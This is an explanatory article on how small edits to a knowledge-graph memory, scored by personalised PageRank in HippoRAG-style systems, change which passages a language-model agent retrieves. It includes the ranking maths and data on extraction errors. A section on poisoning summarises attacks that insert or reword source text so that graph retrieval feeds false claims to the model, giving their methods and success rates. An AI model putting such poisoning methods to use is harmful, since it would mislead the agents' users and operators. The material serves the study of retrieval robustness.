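# How small edits to a knowledge graph change what a language-model agent retrieves

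## How an agent's graph memory chooses passages

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, using tools and talking with people. Agents that run for weeks usually keep an external store of old conversation turns, documents, and facts taken from either. When a question comes in, a search program picks a few of these records and pastes them into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. A record that the search leaves out has no effect on the answer, however relevant it is.

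In many recent systems, the agent's memory includes a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities or passages and whose edges record relations between them. The search program ranks passages by a computation over this network, most often personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. The ranking depends on the edges as well as the text, so adding, deleting or reweighting a few edges near the point where the computation starts can change which passages the agent reads, even if the text of every passage stays the same. The usual reference points for this kind of ranking are HippoRAG, from 2024, and its successor HippoRAG 2, from 2025.

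### Why agents search an outside memory

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, and it can read only a limited amount at once, its context window. *Graph-based Agent Memory*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), gives both limits as reasons for an external memory and adds that an agent with no record of its earlier attempts tends to repeat its mistakes. *AtomMem* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several familiar failures in long conversations: the agent forgets what the user prefers, asks again about something already settled, or contradicts a fact it had accepted.

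Pasting the whole history into the prompt is expensive, as Paul, Sharma and Sareen (2026) point out in *GAAMA*, and it can also make answers less accurate. In *MemORAI*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long two-person conversations. When the model read the complete record of each conversation, up to 128,000 tokens, a judge model accepted 33% of its answers, compared with 60% when it read only what their own memory system had selected. The model was fairly small (gpt-oss-20b), so a stronger one might do better with the long prompt.

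Retrieval selects stored text to give the model. In its simplest form, the designer splits the store into passages, such as paragraphs or conversation turns, and an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The encoder also embeds the question, and the program compares the question's embedding with every passage's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. It then gives the model the k closest passages, called the top k, where k is often 5. An older method, BM25, needs no encoder. It scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

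Both methods score each passage separately, so they can miss evidence that is spread over several. For example, a question from the MuSiQue benchmark about the district where Alhandra was born requires two passages. One describes Alhandra as a Portuguese footballer born in Vila Franca de Xira, and the other describes Vila Franca de Xira as a municipality in the Lisbon District. The second passage doesn't mention the footballer, so nothing in its wording connects it to the question. ColBERTv2, a strong embedding-based retriever of its day, ranked the Alhandra passage first, followed by two unrelated ones. Researchers call questions like this multi-hop because answering them means going from one passage to another.

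One solution is to search repeatedly. In a method called IRCoT, the model reads the first results, reasons briefly, and searches again with what it has learned. This works on the Alhandra question, but every round requires another model call, and some questions offer no single chain of facts to follow. For example, "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" involves thousands of Stanford professors and thousands of Alzheimer's researchers. If no passage mentions both the university and the disease, a search has no obvious starting point. In a graph, the right professor is a node with paths to both Stanford and Alzheimer's, so a ranking that favours nodes close to both will find him.

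### HippoRAG

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system named after the hippocampus and based on one theory of human memory. In that theory, the cortex holds memories and the hippocampus holds an index of the links between them. In the system, the passages correspond to the memories and the knowledge graph to the index.

The graph is built once, before any question arrives. A language model reads each passage and lists the named entities in it. It then receives a second prompt, which includes that list, and generates triples of subject, relation and object. From the footballer's passage it produces, among others, (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira). Subjects and objects become nodes, and each relation becomes an edge. Relations have no fixed vocabulary, so the model can phrase them in any way.

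The same place or person will appear under slightly different names, so the system adds synonym edges. An encoder compares node names, and the system links any pair whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For the 11,656 passages of the MuSiQue corpus, the model extracted 107,448 distinct triples, while the similarity test with the ColBERTv2 encoder added 191,636 synonym edges. Finally, the system stores a table of how many times each phrase occurs in each passage.

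When the agent receives a question, a language model picks out the named entities, and the encoder matches each one to the most similar node in the graph. These matched nodes are called seeds. The system gives every seed equal weight, then divides that weight by the number of passages the seed occurs in, so entities that occur in fewer passages count for more. It then runs personalised PageRank from the seeds, which gives every node in the graph a score that decreases with distance from the seeds.

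HippoRAG converts these phrase scores into passage scores using its table of counts. For each passage, it multiplies the score of every phrase by the number of times the phrase occurs there and adds up the results. Passages are not nodes in this graph. In the Alhandra case, the only seed is the node "Alhandra". The edge "born in" carries part of its score to "Vila Franca de Xira", and the passage about the town, which contains that phrase, ranks second.

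The system's weak point was its dependence on names. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues traced 48 of 100 errors they examined on MuSiQue to the step that extracts entities from the question. For "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" the only seed was "Windows 8", so everything about browsers or release dates was lost. Another 28 errors came from missing or wrong triples. In the remaining 24, the seeds and the graph were fine, but the walk still gave more weight to the wrong part of the graph, often because several passages covered very similar topics.

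### HippoRAG 2

The successor, described in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the triples, the synonym edges and the walk, but changes how it adds passages to the graph and how it chooses seeds for a question.

Each passage now has a node, with an edge labelled "contains" to every phrase the model extracted from it. The MuSiQue graph, built with Llama-3.3-70B as the extracting model and NV-Embed-v2 as the encoder, has 85,288 phrase nodes, 11,656 passage nodes and about 1.4 million edges. About 80% of those edges are synonym edges, so most of the edges the ranking uses come from a similarity threshold rather than from anything stated in a passage.

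Retrieval goes as follows.

1. The encoder compares the whole question, rather than the names in it, with the triples in the graph and returns the five most similar.
2. A language model reads the question and these triples and throws out the ones that do not bear on it. It may throw out all of them.
3. If no triple survives, the system ignores the graph and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question.
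4. Otherwise the subjects and objects of the surviving triples become seeds, five at most. Each gets a weight equal to the average score of the surviving triples it appears in.
5. Every passage in the store becomes a seed as well, with a weight equal to its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05.
6. The program runs personalised PageRank from all these seeds and ranks the passage nodes by their own scores. The top five go to the model that writes the answer.

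When a question triggers the fallback in step 3, the walk never runs, so no edge affects the ranking. This happened for 18 of 100 sampled questions on which the system had missed at least one needed passage, because the filter left them with no triples.

The factor of 0.05 in step 5 gives any one passage little weight next to a phrase seed's weight of around 1, but every passage gets some. With 11,656 passages, an average weight of only 0.001 would add up to nearly 12, while five phrase seeds can contribute about 5. Much of the walk may therefore restart at passages, spread thinly over the store. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues chose 0.05 by trying values from 0.01 to 0.5 on validation questions, and accuracy moved by less than three points over the whole range. They were tuning for accuracy, which is a separate matter from whether weight on passages also steadies the ranking when edges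 change.

The same paper works through the question of which county Erik Hort's birthplace belongs to. The encoder returns five triples about Hort, a soccer player, and the filter keeps two, that he was born in Montebello and that he was born in New York. The phrase seeds are then "Montebello" with weight 1.0, "Erik Hort" with 0.995 and "New York" with 0.989. The passage on Hort gets a weight of 0.05, one on Horton Park in Minnesota gets 0.031 and one on Hertfordshire gets 0.028. After the walk, the passages rank in the order Erik Hort, Horton Park, Montebello, Hertfordshire, and Hull County in Quebec.

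The Montebello passage answers the question because it places the village in Rockland County. Embedding search alone ranked Hort, Horton Park and Hertfordshire as its top three, so the graph did raise the needed passage, though not to the top. Horton Park is related to Hort only by a few shared letters, and it presumably holds second place because of its restart weight. Even in a showcase example, the needed passage is only two places above the cut-off, among passages that ranked high because of resemblance.

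Edits can affect a passage's score more directly in HippoRAG 2 than in HippoRAG, because HippoRAG 2 treats passages as nodes like any other and an edge can end at one. In HippoRAG, an edge can raise a passage's score only by raising the scores of the phrases in it.

### Personalised PageRank

Both systems score nodes by personalised PageRank, which is based on a random walk over the graph. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with probability α. Otherwise it follows an edge from its current node, choosing heavier edges more often. A node's score, also called its walk mass, is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

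Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, write this down for a graph with weighted, two-way edges. Let w_uv be the weight of the edge between nodes u and v. The strength of u, written str(u), is the total weight of all edges at u. A walker who leaves u along an edge arrives at v with probability P_uv = w_uv / str(u), and these probabilities make up the transition matrix P. The restart weights r say where a restarting walker lands: r(v) is the probability of landing on v, so r is zero away from the seeds and its entries sum to 1. The scores π are then the solution of

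π = αr + (1−α)Pᵀπ

The superscript T means that rows and columns of P change places, because the equation collects what arrives at a node, while a row of P describes what leaves it. For a single node v the equation reads

π(v) = α r(v) + (1−α) Σ_u π(u) P_uv

A node's mass is what restarts put there directly plus a share of each neighbour's mass. Each neighbour divides its mass among all its edges in proportion to their weights, so a neighbour with two edges passes much more along each one than a neighbour with two hundred.

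A computer can solve the equation by starting from any set of scores that sum to 1, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round shrinks the remaining error to at most 1−α times what it was, so with α = 0.5 about twenty rounds cut it by a factor of a million. The equation has exactly one solution, and its scores always sum to 1, so one node's score can rise only if other nodes' scores fall by the same total.

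Writing the repetition out in full gives another useful view of the same scores:

π = α [ r + (1−α)Pᵀr + (1−α)²(Pᵀ)²r + … ]

The first term represents a walker that has just restarted, the second a walker one step later, and so on. With α = 0.5, the setting in HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2, half the probability mass belongs to walkers still at the seed where they restarted, a quarter to walkers one step on, and an eighth to walkers two steps on. This is why the part of the graph immediately around the seeds has so much influence on the scores. The computation covers the whole graph, but a node ten steps out gets almost none of the mass.

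The term "damping factor" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In most writing on PageRank it is the chance that the walk continues, 1−α, but Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues use it for the chance that the walk restarts, α. The two readings agree at their value of 0.5 but not at other values. Paul and colleagues report a damping factor "α = 0.6", and their formula shows that 0.6 is the chance of continuing, so in the notation above their α is 0.4. The α of Chen, Liang and Xie (2026), in *TAGGRAPH*, and the d of Pham and colleagues are also chances of continuing. The only safe way to tell which meaning a paper uses is to check which factor multiplies the restart term in its formula.

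### A four-node example

A very small graph is enough to see the ranking at work. It has a seed s, another entity e, and two passages, A and B. There are three edges, all of weight 1: s–A, s–e and e–B. Passage A mentions the seed. Passage B mentions e, and one may think of s–e as a synonym edge, so that no passage needs to name both entities. The walk restarts only at s, with α = 0.5. (HippoRAG 2 would put some restart weight on A and B too, which the example leaves out to keep the arithmetic short.)

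The strengths are 2 for s, 2 for e, and 1 for each passage. The equation for each node is then

- π(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 · [π(A) + π(e)/2]
- π(A) = 1/2 · π(s)/2
- π(e) = 1/2 · [π(s)/2 + π(B)]
- π(B) = 1/2 · π(e)/2

From the equation for A, π(A) is a quarter of π(s), and from the equation for B, π(B) is a quarter of π(e). Putting the value for B into the equation for e gives π(e) = (2/7)π(s), and so π(B) = (1/14)π(s). The four scores must sum to 1, which makes π(s) equal to 28/45. Repetition gets to the same place quickly from a start with all the mass on s:

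| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (seed) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 28/45 ≈ 0.622 |
| A (passage) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.172 | 7/45 ≈ 0.156 |
| e (entity) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.203 | 8/45 ≈ 0.178 |
| B (passage) | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 2/45 ≈ 0.044 |

Only passages can enter the prompt, so e drops out despite its higher score, and A (7/45) ranks ahead of B (2/45). If k is 1, the agent reads A. The seed sends 7/45 each to A and e. The extra 1/45 at e is mass that went from e to B and back.

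In the same situation, HippoRAG's original scoring would use a graph containing only s and e, joined by one edge, with scores of 2/3 for s and 1/3 for e. Passage A contains s once and passage B contains e once, so the passages would also score 2/3 and 1/3. A would still rank first, but with 2 times B's score, compared with 3.5 times in the graph with passage nodes.

Misreading the damping factor can also change a passage's score substantially. If a paper gives a value of 0.6 and means the chance of continuing, passage B in the example scores about 0.062. If it means the chance of restarting, B scores about 0.030, half as much. A and B stay in the same order here, but the order of passages could change in a store where hundreds have similar scores near the cut-off.

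### Agent memories that use the same walk

HippoRAG was tested mostly on encyclopaedia articles. By 2026 several groups had used the same kind of walk in memories for agents that talk with people. These memories differ mainly in what the nodes are and where the edges come from.

AtomMem, the memory Yao and colleagues describe, stores self-contained facts as nodes. An edge connects two facts if they share keywords, belong to the same event, or come from neighbouring turns of a conversation. A similarity search picks the seed facts, the program builds a small graph around them, and a random walk with restarts over that graph determines which facts the model reads.

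GAAMA stores conversation turns word for word, alongside facts, topics and more general reflections that a language model derives from them. It has no nodes for people because nearly every turn in a conversation involves one of the speakers, so a speaker's node would have an edge to almost everything. Mass that reached such a node would spread over the entire history and raise each turn's score by about the same small amount, which would barely change the ranking. GAAMA also limits the walk's influence on the final score by giving it a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for plain similarity to the question.

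In AdaptiveGraph, the PageRank version of Chen and colleagues' system, the nodes include topical tags and files that each hold one exchange with the user. Edges run from tags through topics to files, and other edges link consecutive files in chronological order. The walk starts from tags that match the question and from files that share distinctive words with it. MemORAI also recomputes the edge weights for every question. For example, an edge from an entity to a turn weighs more when the entity's description resembles the question. Pham and colleagues did this because, with fixed weights, well-connected nodes can crowd out a relevant node that has few edges.

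### What the graph buys

The standard measure is recall@5, the share of gold passages (those the benchmark marks in advance as needed) that appear among the first five retrieved. The table compares each HippoRAG system with a strong embedding retriever from the same period, on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ColBERTv2 | HippoRAG | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG 2 |
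|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 49.2 | 51.9 | 69.7 | 74.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 90.4 |
| HotpotQA | 79.3 | 77.7 | 94.5 | 96.3 |

HippoRAG's largest gain was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it scored 89.1 against 68.2. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark suits the method because its questions revolve around named entities. The gain on MuSiQue was under three points, and there was a small loss on HotpotQA, where questions depend less on combining passages. The share of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions for which all the needed passages appeared in the top five, a stricter measure, rose from 37% to 76%.

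One experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the walk. The researchers kept the graph and seeds unchanged but replaced PageRank with the seeds' own weights, so that only passages naming a seed could score. Recall@5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 89.1 to 61.4. Spreading a little weight to the seeds' direct neighbours raised it only to 74.7. The edges, and the way the walk uses them, account for most of the improvement. But the wording of these questions gives little help in finding the second passage, so its place in the top five depends on a few edges.

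HippoRAG 2's recall@5 was about 7 points higher than its embedding retriever's, averaged over the three benchmarks. Its answers improved less, with an average gain of about 4 points in F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, over four multi-hop benchmarks. The gain over its predecessor, HippoRAG, was larger on a set of simple factual questions, where HippoRAG 2 found 78% of the needed passages and HippoRAG found 44%. Removing the passage nodes from HippoRAG 2 lowered average multi-hop recall by 6 points, while removing the filter on triples lowered it by less than 1.

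For conversations, the evidence is more mixed. In Paul and colleagues' comparison on LoCoMo, GAAMA scored 79.1, HippoRAG 2 78.2 and plain retrieval 74.9. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) gives HippoRAG 2 an average of 53.2 over six memory tests, compared with 48.8 for BM25 and 41.1 for an embedding retriever. But *MemCode* (2026) reports a near tie. HippoRAG 2 answered 1,200 of 1,540 LoCoMo questions correctly, and a method with no explicit graph answered 1,203. HippoRAG 2's graph, with 17,275 nodes and 109,779 edges, took 12,779 extra model calls to build, and each query took 2.9 seconds, compared with 0.06 for the other method.

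Two further results count against graph memory. A HippoRAG-style memory in *AgentMemBench* (2026) did well on shorter histories, scoring 0.941 on one dataset, but scored only 0.370 on LoCoMo. The benchmark's designers suspect errors in extracting entities. However, they tested a simplified adapter, and the full HippoRAG 2 has scored well on LoCoMo elsewhere, which suggests that the adaptation explains part of the drop. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is harder to discount, because every method in it except one outside reference searched the same extracted notes. They scored each method on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of long chat histories, by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the first result is always relevant. Their PageRank version scored 0.844, compared with 0.718 for their best method that only follows edges locally, but BM25, which uses no graph, scored 0.867.

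With a different extraction model, removing only the walk from the PageRank version lowered the score by 0.020, and removing only the restart weight on files lowered it by 0.119. On another benchmark, with short personal narratives, removing the walk raised the score by 0.158. How much what an agent retrieves depends on its graph's edges therefore varies a good deal between memories, even those that run the same algorithm.

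## What counts as a small edit and where edits come from

A graph memory changes whenever someone adds a document, a conversation continues, or the program that builds the graph runs again. The random walk uses only the graph's edge weights, so an edit is a change in those weights. Let w′_uv be the new value of the weight w_uv, with 0 meaning no edge. A small edit changes only a few weights and leaves the text of every existing passage the same.

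| Edit | What happens to the weights | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 0 becomes positive | A new triple or synonym link |
| Edge deleted | Positive becomes 0 | Someone withdraws a source |
| Edge reweighted | One positive value replaces another | A second source repeats a relation |
| Two entities merged | All edges of one node move to the other | The program decides two names mean the same thing |
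| Fact marked expired | The weight becomes 0 for searches of current facts | A newer statement contradicts the old one |

A merge can change retrieval more than a single new edge can. In the four-node example, passage B is connected to the entity e and scores well below passage A. If the program merges e with the seed s, both passages connect directly to the seed and each scores 1/6, even though neither passage has changed. *Less is More* (2025) argues that graph retrieval without merging reduces to ordinary retrieval, because triples from different passages then have no nodes in common.

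Expiry is less obviously an edit because the fact stays in the store. In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) describe a graph builder that keeps start and end dates for each fact. When a later text reports that John Doe is no longer chief executive of a company, the program adds an end date to the old fact. A search limited to current facts then skips that edge as if it had been deleted. Graphiti, an open-source graph memory, also expires facts.

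### Measuring how small an edit is

We can measure the size of an edit by counting the pairs of nodes whose weight changed, adding up the absolute changes |w′_uv − w_uv|, or dividing the count by the number of edges in the graph. An edit can be small by one measure and large by another. In their main tests on HippoRAG 2, Fei and colleagues always added six edges but raised their weight setting from 1 to 120, which increased the total added weight from 5.5 to 660. One of their graphs has 104,480 nodes and 556,149 edges, so six edges are about 0.001% of its edges.

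The share of the whole graph is the least informative of these numbers, because most of the walk mass stays near the seeds. A new edge's weight relative to the strength of the node it touches is more useful. An edge of weight 1 makes up a quarter of the new strength of a node that had strength 3, but less than half a percent if the node had strength 200. A budget should therefore specify where edges may be added as well as how many.

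Merges fit badly into any of these budgets. Merging two well-connected entities is a single decision by the program, but it can move hundreds of edges and so cause a large change in weights.

### Edits and false passages

Inserting a false passage into the store is a different kind of interference from editing the graph's edges. It works if the agent reads the passage and treats it as true, and anyone who inspects the prompt can find the false sentence and look up its source. An edit to the edges changes which passages appear in the prompt, but all of them can be genuine and unaltered.

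True new passages are a harder case. Suppose a user correctly tells the agent that Dana has moved from the Leeds office to the Porto office. The program stores this as a new passage and extracts an edge between Dana and Porto. On the next question about Dana, some walk mass goes to Porto and on to old passages about the Porto office, which leaves less for the old passages about Dana.

If the new passage reaches the top five, it displaces another passage, as any new document might. But it can also stay out of the top five and cause an old Porto passage to replace an old Dana passage, so the selection changes without any new text reaching the model. Fei and colleagues call this an unseen change if none of the selected passages comes from the writer who added the new one. In one of their tests, short added passages caused unseen changes on more than a third of questions.

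So adding a true passage can be both an ordinary update and a structural edit. To separate the two effects, one can rank the passages twice, once with the new passage in the store but not connected to the graph, so that it can be retrieved only by its wording, and once with its edges in place. Any difference in which old passages rank highest is due to the edges.

Like its predecessor, HippoRAG 2 gives an entity less restart weight the more passages name it, so another passage about Dana lowers Dana's weight relative to the question's other seeds. A new passage can therefore change both the restart weights, r, and the transition matrix, P, while an edit to edges alone does not change r. The comparison above isolates the effect of the edges only if r is the same in both runs.

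### Errors in extraction

Many edits come from the program that builds the graph, not from someone deliberately changing it. Some extraction errors do not affect the ranking, because the walk ignores edge labels. In an example from *LinearRAG* (2025), a program turns a sentence saying that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity into a triple saying that he did. The false triple joins Einstein to relativity, but a correct one would probably join them too. The error could still affect which seeds HippoRAG 2 chooses, because that step compares the question with the wording of the triples.

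The same goes for lost details. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A2RAG* a document that permits a bank to make high-leverage trades in a region as long as daily volatility stays below 2%. The extracted triple may keep the permission but drop the condition. In their experience, the connections in such graphs are often largely correct even when details are missing, so they use the graph to find passages and take the facts from the passages.

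Missing edges are a bigger problem for the walk. Lairgi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles about COVID-19 and compared the extracted facts with a reference set that human annotators had checked. The model found 40.5% of the reference facts, and 66.7% of the facts it extracted matched the reference. When they first split the paragraphs into single-fact sentences, the model found 72.0% of the reference facts, but the share that matched fell to 57.2%, partly because the splitting produced plausible inferences that the reference set did not contain.

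*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a much lower error rate. An audit of 6,014 triples from a research agent found 2.4% of them faulty: 1.48% were only loosely related to the evidence, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning. The gap is smaller than it looks because a comparison with a fixed list penalises any triple that the list omits, while the audit checked only triples that the model had produced. The audit therefore could not count the facts that the model had missed, and a graph with very few wrong edges can still lack many of the right ones.

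### Variation between runs and models

Extraction from the same text can also give different graphs on different days. Lairgi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times with the same prompt and temperature 0, which should make output most repeatable. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of facts two runs share divided by the number of distinct facts across both. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to claims extracted from models' written reasoning.

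| Text | Items compared | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| News paragraphs | Facts with dates | 0.21–0.22 |
| The same news, as single-fact sentences | Facts with dates | 0.53–0.55 |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek V3.2 | Distinct claims | 0.79 |
| Reasoning by Kimi-K2 Thinking | Distinct claims | 0.89 |

An overlap of 0.21 means that only about a third of the facts from one run appear in the other. This comparison counts two facts that differ only in a date as different, but the walk would treat them as the same edge, so the overlap between bare edges was probably higher. Still, news paragraphs seem much less stable as material than written reasoning.

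Counting entities can make a graph look more stable than it is. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) reports 94 and 91 entities from two runs on one document, and 83 and 86 from two more at temperature 0. The totals in each pair are close, but the runs also differed in the entities' descriptions and links to the text. Two runs per setting are too few to tell what temperature does. Everything after extraction in that system is reproducible, so it seems sensible for experiments on edits to save the extracted triples and build every version of the graph from them.

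The choice of model matters too. Lairgi and colleagues found that nearly all of the five models they tried left out more facts as the input grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it only had to list single facts, but it also left out more when it had to turn longer text into dated relations. Two operators with identical documents could therefore end up with different edges if they used different passage lengths or models.

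All this is far more change than six edges. However, an agent that adds passages as they arrive normally extracts each one only once, so the variation doesn't show until someone rebuilds the graph. Errors and variation are also spread across the graph, mostly far from the seeds of any given question. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' *MemGraphRAG* (2026), removing 40% of the triples with rare relation patterns raised answer accuracy slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%. Many edges evidently contribute little to average accuracy, but the average can stay level while some questions gain the passage they need and others lose it.

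### Synonym links and routine updates

Synonym edges far outnumber the others in HippoRAG 2's MuSiQue graph, so mistakes in matching names could matter more than mistakes in triples. Changing the encoder but keeping the similarity threshold can also add or remove many edges, because encoders differ in how high they score unrelated names. *ConRAG* (2026) makes this change in a test of HippoRAG 2 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

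Similar names can refer to different things. Lairgi and colleagues merge entities whose similarity exceeds 0.8, and they acknowledge that their program can confuse GPT-5 with GPT-3.5. Such mistakes were rare in their test, where precision was 99.4% for their own merging and 96.7% for Graphiti's, which uses a language model. But the MuSiQue graph has roughly 1.1 million synonym edges, so even a 1% error rate would produce about 11,000 wrong edges.

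The opposite error is to leave one entity split across several nodes. In the currency-trading records that Liu and colleagues worked with, the same company appears as "CFH", "CFH Clearing" and "[GUI] CFH". Without a link between these names, a walk that starts at one of them may never reach the passages attached to the others. Adding the link later is a small, useful edit.

Other edits are updates that the designers intended. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a memory that keeps superseded relations but leaves them out of searches for current facts. It can also archive entities that seem unimportant, based on their age, number of connections, and how often and how recently a search has retrieved them. Archiving hides an entity from retrieval, which in a walk-based memory would amount to deleting all its edges at once. Because archiving depends partly on past searches, what an agent looked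 up last month could affect what it finds today. The system can list every relation added or superseded since a given time, so an operator can at least see how much has changed.

### Other writers

Many memories accept additions from several writers. A conversation memory stores the other speaker's turns in the same graph as the user's, and they are often needed. In the LoCoMo conversations that Fei and colleagues tested, more than half of one speaker's questions depended on something the other had said. In a shared memory, several agents may store their conclusions, and tools may store whatever they fetch.

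Some systems let a writer add edges without adding a passage. Zep, a memory service built on Graphiti, accepts a fact linking two named entities. LightRAG, another graph retrieval system, accepts entities and relationships directly. The reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets each connected agent create relations. HippoRAG 2 accepts only text and extracts the edges itself. Researchers who insert edges directly into a HippoRAG 2 graph measure how its ranking responds, but a writer who can submit only text has less control over the result.

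Bulk imports bring in text from people who have no account on the system. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, assume that a web crawler collects pages for the graph, so anyone who can edit a public page can potentially write to the graph. A person correcting an encyclopaedia article may change an agent's graph without knowing the graph exists.

### Changing the text to change the graph

Several groups have tested the effects of deliberately altering the source text, usually called poisoning. They mainly target LightRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG, which groups entities into communities and answers from summaries of them. Neither system ranks passages by personalised PageRank in these tests, so the results are evidence about the step from text to graph and only indirect evidence about the PageRank walk.

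Older poisoning methods add a passage that resembles the question and contains a wrong answer. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, PoisonedRAG, on four sets of about 300 questions each. On questions from MuSiQue, it succeeded 88.4% of the time against ordinary retrieval, 57.6% against GraphRAG and 59.6% against LightRAG. The difference was smaller on medical questions, where the success rates were 69.5%, 58.9% and 56.8%, respectively.

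They offer two explanations. The extracting model may drop the false claim, especially if it also reads the true version. If the claim does enter the graph, it tends to involve a new entity with few connections, while GraphRAG prioritizes relations between well-connected entities. In the KEPo study, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness. The success of older poisoning methods fell by up to 80% on graph retrieval because the added text formed small clusters with little connection to the rest of the graph.

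Both groups then designed attacks that give false claims better connections. Liang and colleagues' method adds false relations that several questions depend on, together with supporting text, and succeeded up to 98% of the time. KEPo fabricates a history that leads from a true fact to the false one, and it outperformed the earlier methods. In both attacks, the extra edges help a false claim reach the model's prompt, so the success rates don't measure how much harm the edges would do alone.

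In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed words in existing documents without adding new ones. One of their two attacks, which rewrites facts in a few influential places, produced the intended wrong answer on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*. The average change was 155 words, though the paper highlights the minimum, 48 out of 94,496. This attack also puts false text in front of the model.

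Their other attack comes closer to changing only the graph's structure. It alters pronouns and names so that the extracting model no longer links two mentions of the same entity, while each sentence keeps its local meaning. They changed 60 words (0.045%) of a 134,072-word text about the Russo-Ukrainian War. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. With ordinary synonym replacement, accuracy was 85% on both. Detectors that examined the text found almost none of the changes.

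This small edit to the text changed the graph greatly. GraphRAG extracted 379 edges from the original text and 390 from the altered text, and only about 105 were in both. The edit changed more than the graph's structure, since the altered passages are vaguer than the originals and the model reads summaries that GraphRAG generates from the damaged graph.

Some of the difference between the graphs may also be ordinary variation between extractions. The edge overlap was 0.16, and Lairgi and colleagues got only 0.21 from unchanged news paragraphs, though they used a different model and a stricter comparison. Wen and colleagues do not report a second extraction from the clean text. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way, since synonym replacement also forces a new extraction and reduced accuracy much less. But with 20 to 30 questions per document, the ten-point loss from synonyms on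 GraphRAG is two or three questions. Rebuilding the graph several times from the unaltered text would show how much accuracy varies without any attack.

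## What one edge does to the scores

An edit affects the ranking through the transition matrix. Changing a few weights turns the matrix P into a slightly different matrix P′, which changes the scores from π to π′. We can calculate the change in scores exactly, or approximate it using only the scores and strengths from before the edit.

### The exact change

Suppose the restart weights r stay the same. The old and new scores each satisfy the PageRank equation with their own matrix:

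π = αr + (1−α)Pᵀπ

π′ = αr + (1−α)P′ᵀπ′

Subtracting the first from the second removes the restart term. Adding and subtracting (1−α)P′ᵀπ on the right then gives

π′ − π = (1−α)P′ᵀ(π′ − π) + (1−α)Δ, with Δ = (P′ᵀ − Pᵀ)π

and solving for π′ − π gives

π′ − π = (1−α)(I − (1−α)P′ᵀ)⁻¹Δ

Fei and colleagues call this the exact perturbation identity and note that it is a classical result. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any set of scores unchanged. Δ has one entry for each node. If walkers start out distributed across the graph according to the old scores and each takes one step, Δ(v) is the difference between the share who reach v when they follow the old edges and the share who reach it when they follow the new ones. Δ(v) can be nonzero only at the ends of an edited edge and at their neighbours.

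The inverse matrix accounts for all the later steps. Written out, the change is

(1−α)Δ + (1−α)²P′ᵀΔ + (1−α)³(P′ᵀ)²Δ + …

Each term moves the disturbance one step further through the new graph, and its total size is at most 1−α times that of the previous term. Nielsen describes the same effect on the web in *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank*. If CNN's homepage linked to his, his page would gain PageRank, the pages he links to would gain a little, and so on by smaller and smaller amounts.

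Adding an edge redistributes score among the nodes but leaves the total unchanged. Every row of P and P′ sums to 1, because a walker who leaves a node must arrive somewhere, so the entries of Δ sum to zero, as do those of each later term. In Nielsen's example, the gains come from score that CNN's homepage used to pass to the other pages it links to.

If an edit also changes the restart weights from r to r′, the identity gains a second term, α(I − (1−α)P′ᵀ)⁻¹(r′ − r). The absolute values of its entries sum to at most the total absolute change in r. Adding a passage that names one of HippoRAG 2's seeds usually makes both terms nonzero.

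### Capture and drain

Take one new edge of weight W between a seed s and a node t that had no edge between them. The seed's strength rises from str(s) to str(s) + W, so the new edge takes a share θ = W/(W + str(s)) of the walkers who leave s along an edge. This has two effects on Δ:

- **Capture:** the far end t gains π(s)θ.
- **Drain:** each old neighbour v of s loses π(s)P_sv θ.

The amounts drained from the seed's old neighbours add up to the amount t captures. The edge also runs the other way, so the seed captures some mass from t's old neighbours. These amounts are usually small because t's score is usually low.

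Multiplying by 1−α gives the first term of the series. If a writer adds an edge of weight W from each of several seeds to t, the first estimate of t's gain is

capture ≈ (1−α) Σ_s π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

The drain reduces what each old neighbour receives from the seed by the same fraction, θ. A passage that depends entirely on that seed therefore loses about θ of its score, while a passage that also receives mass from elsewhere loses a smaller fraction.

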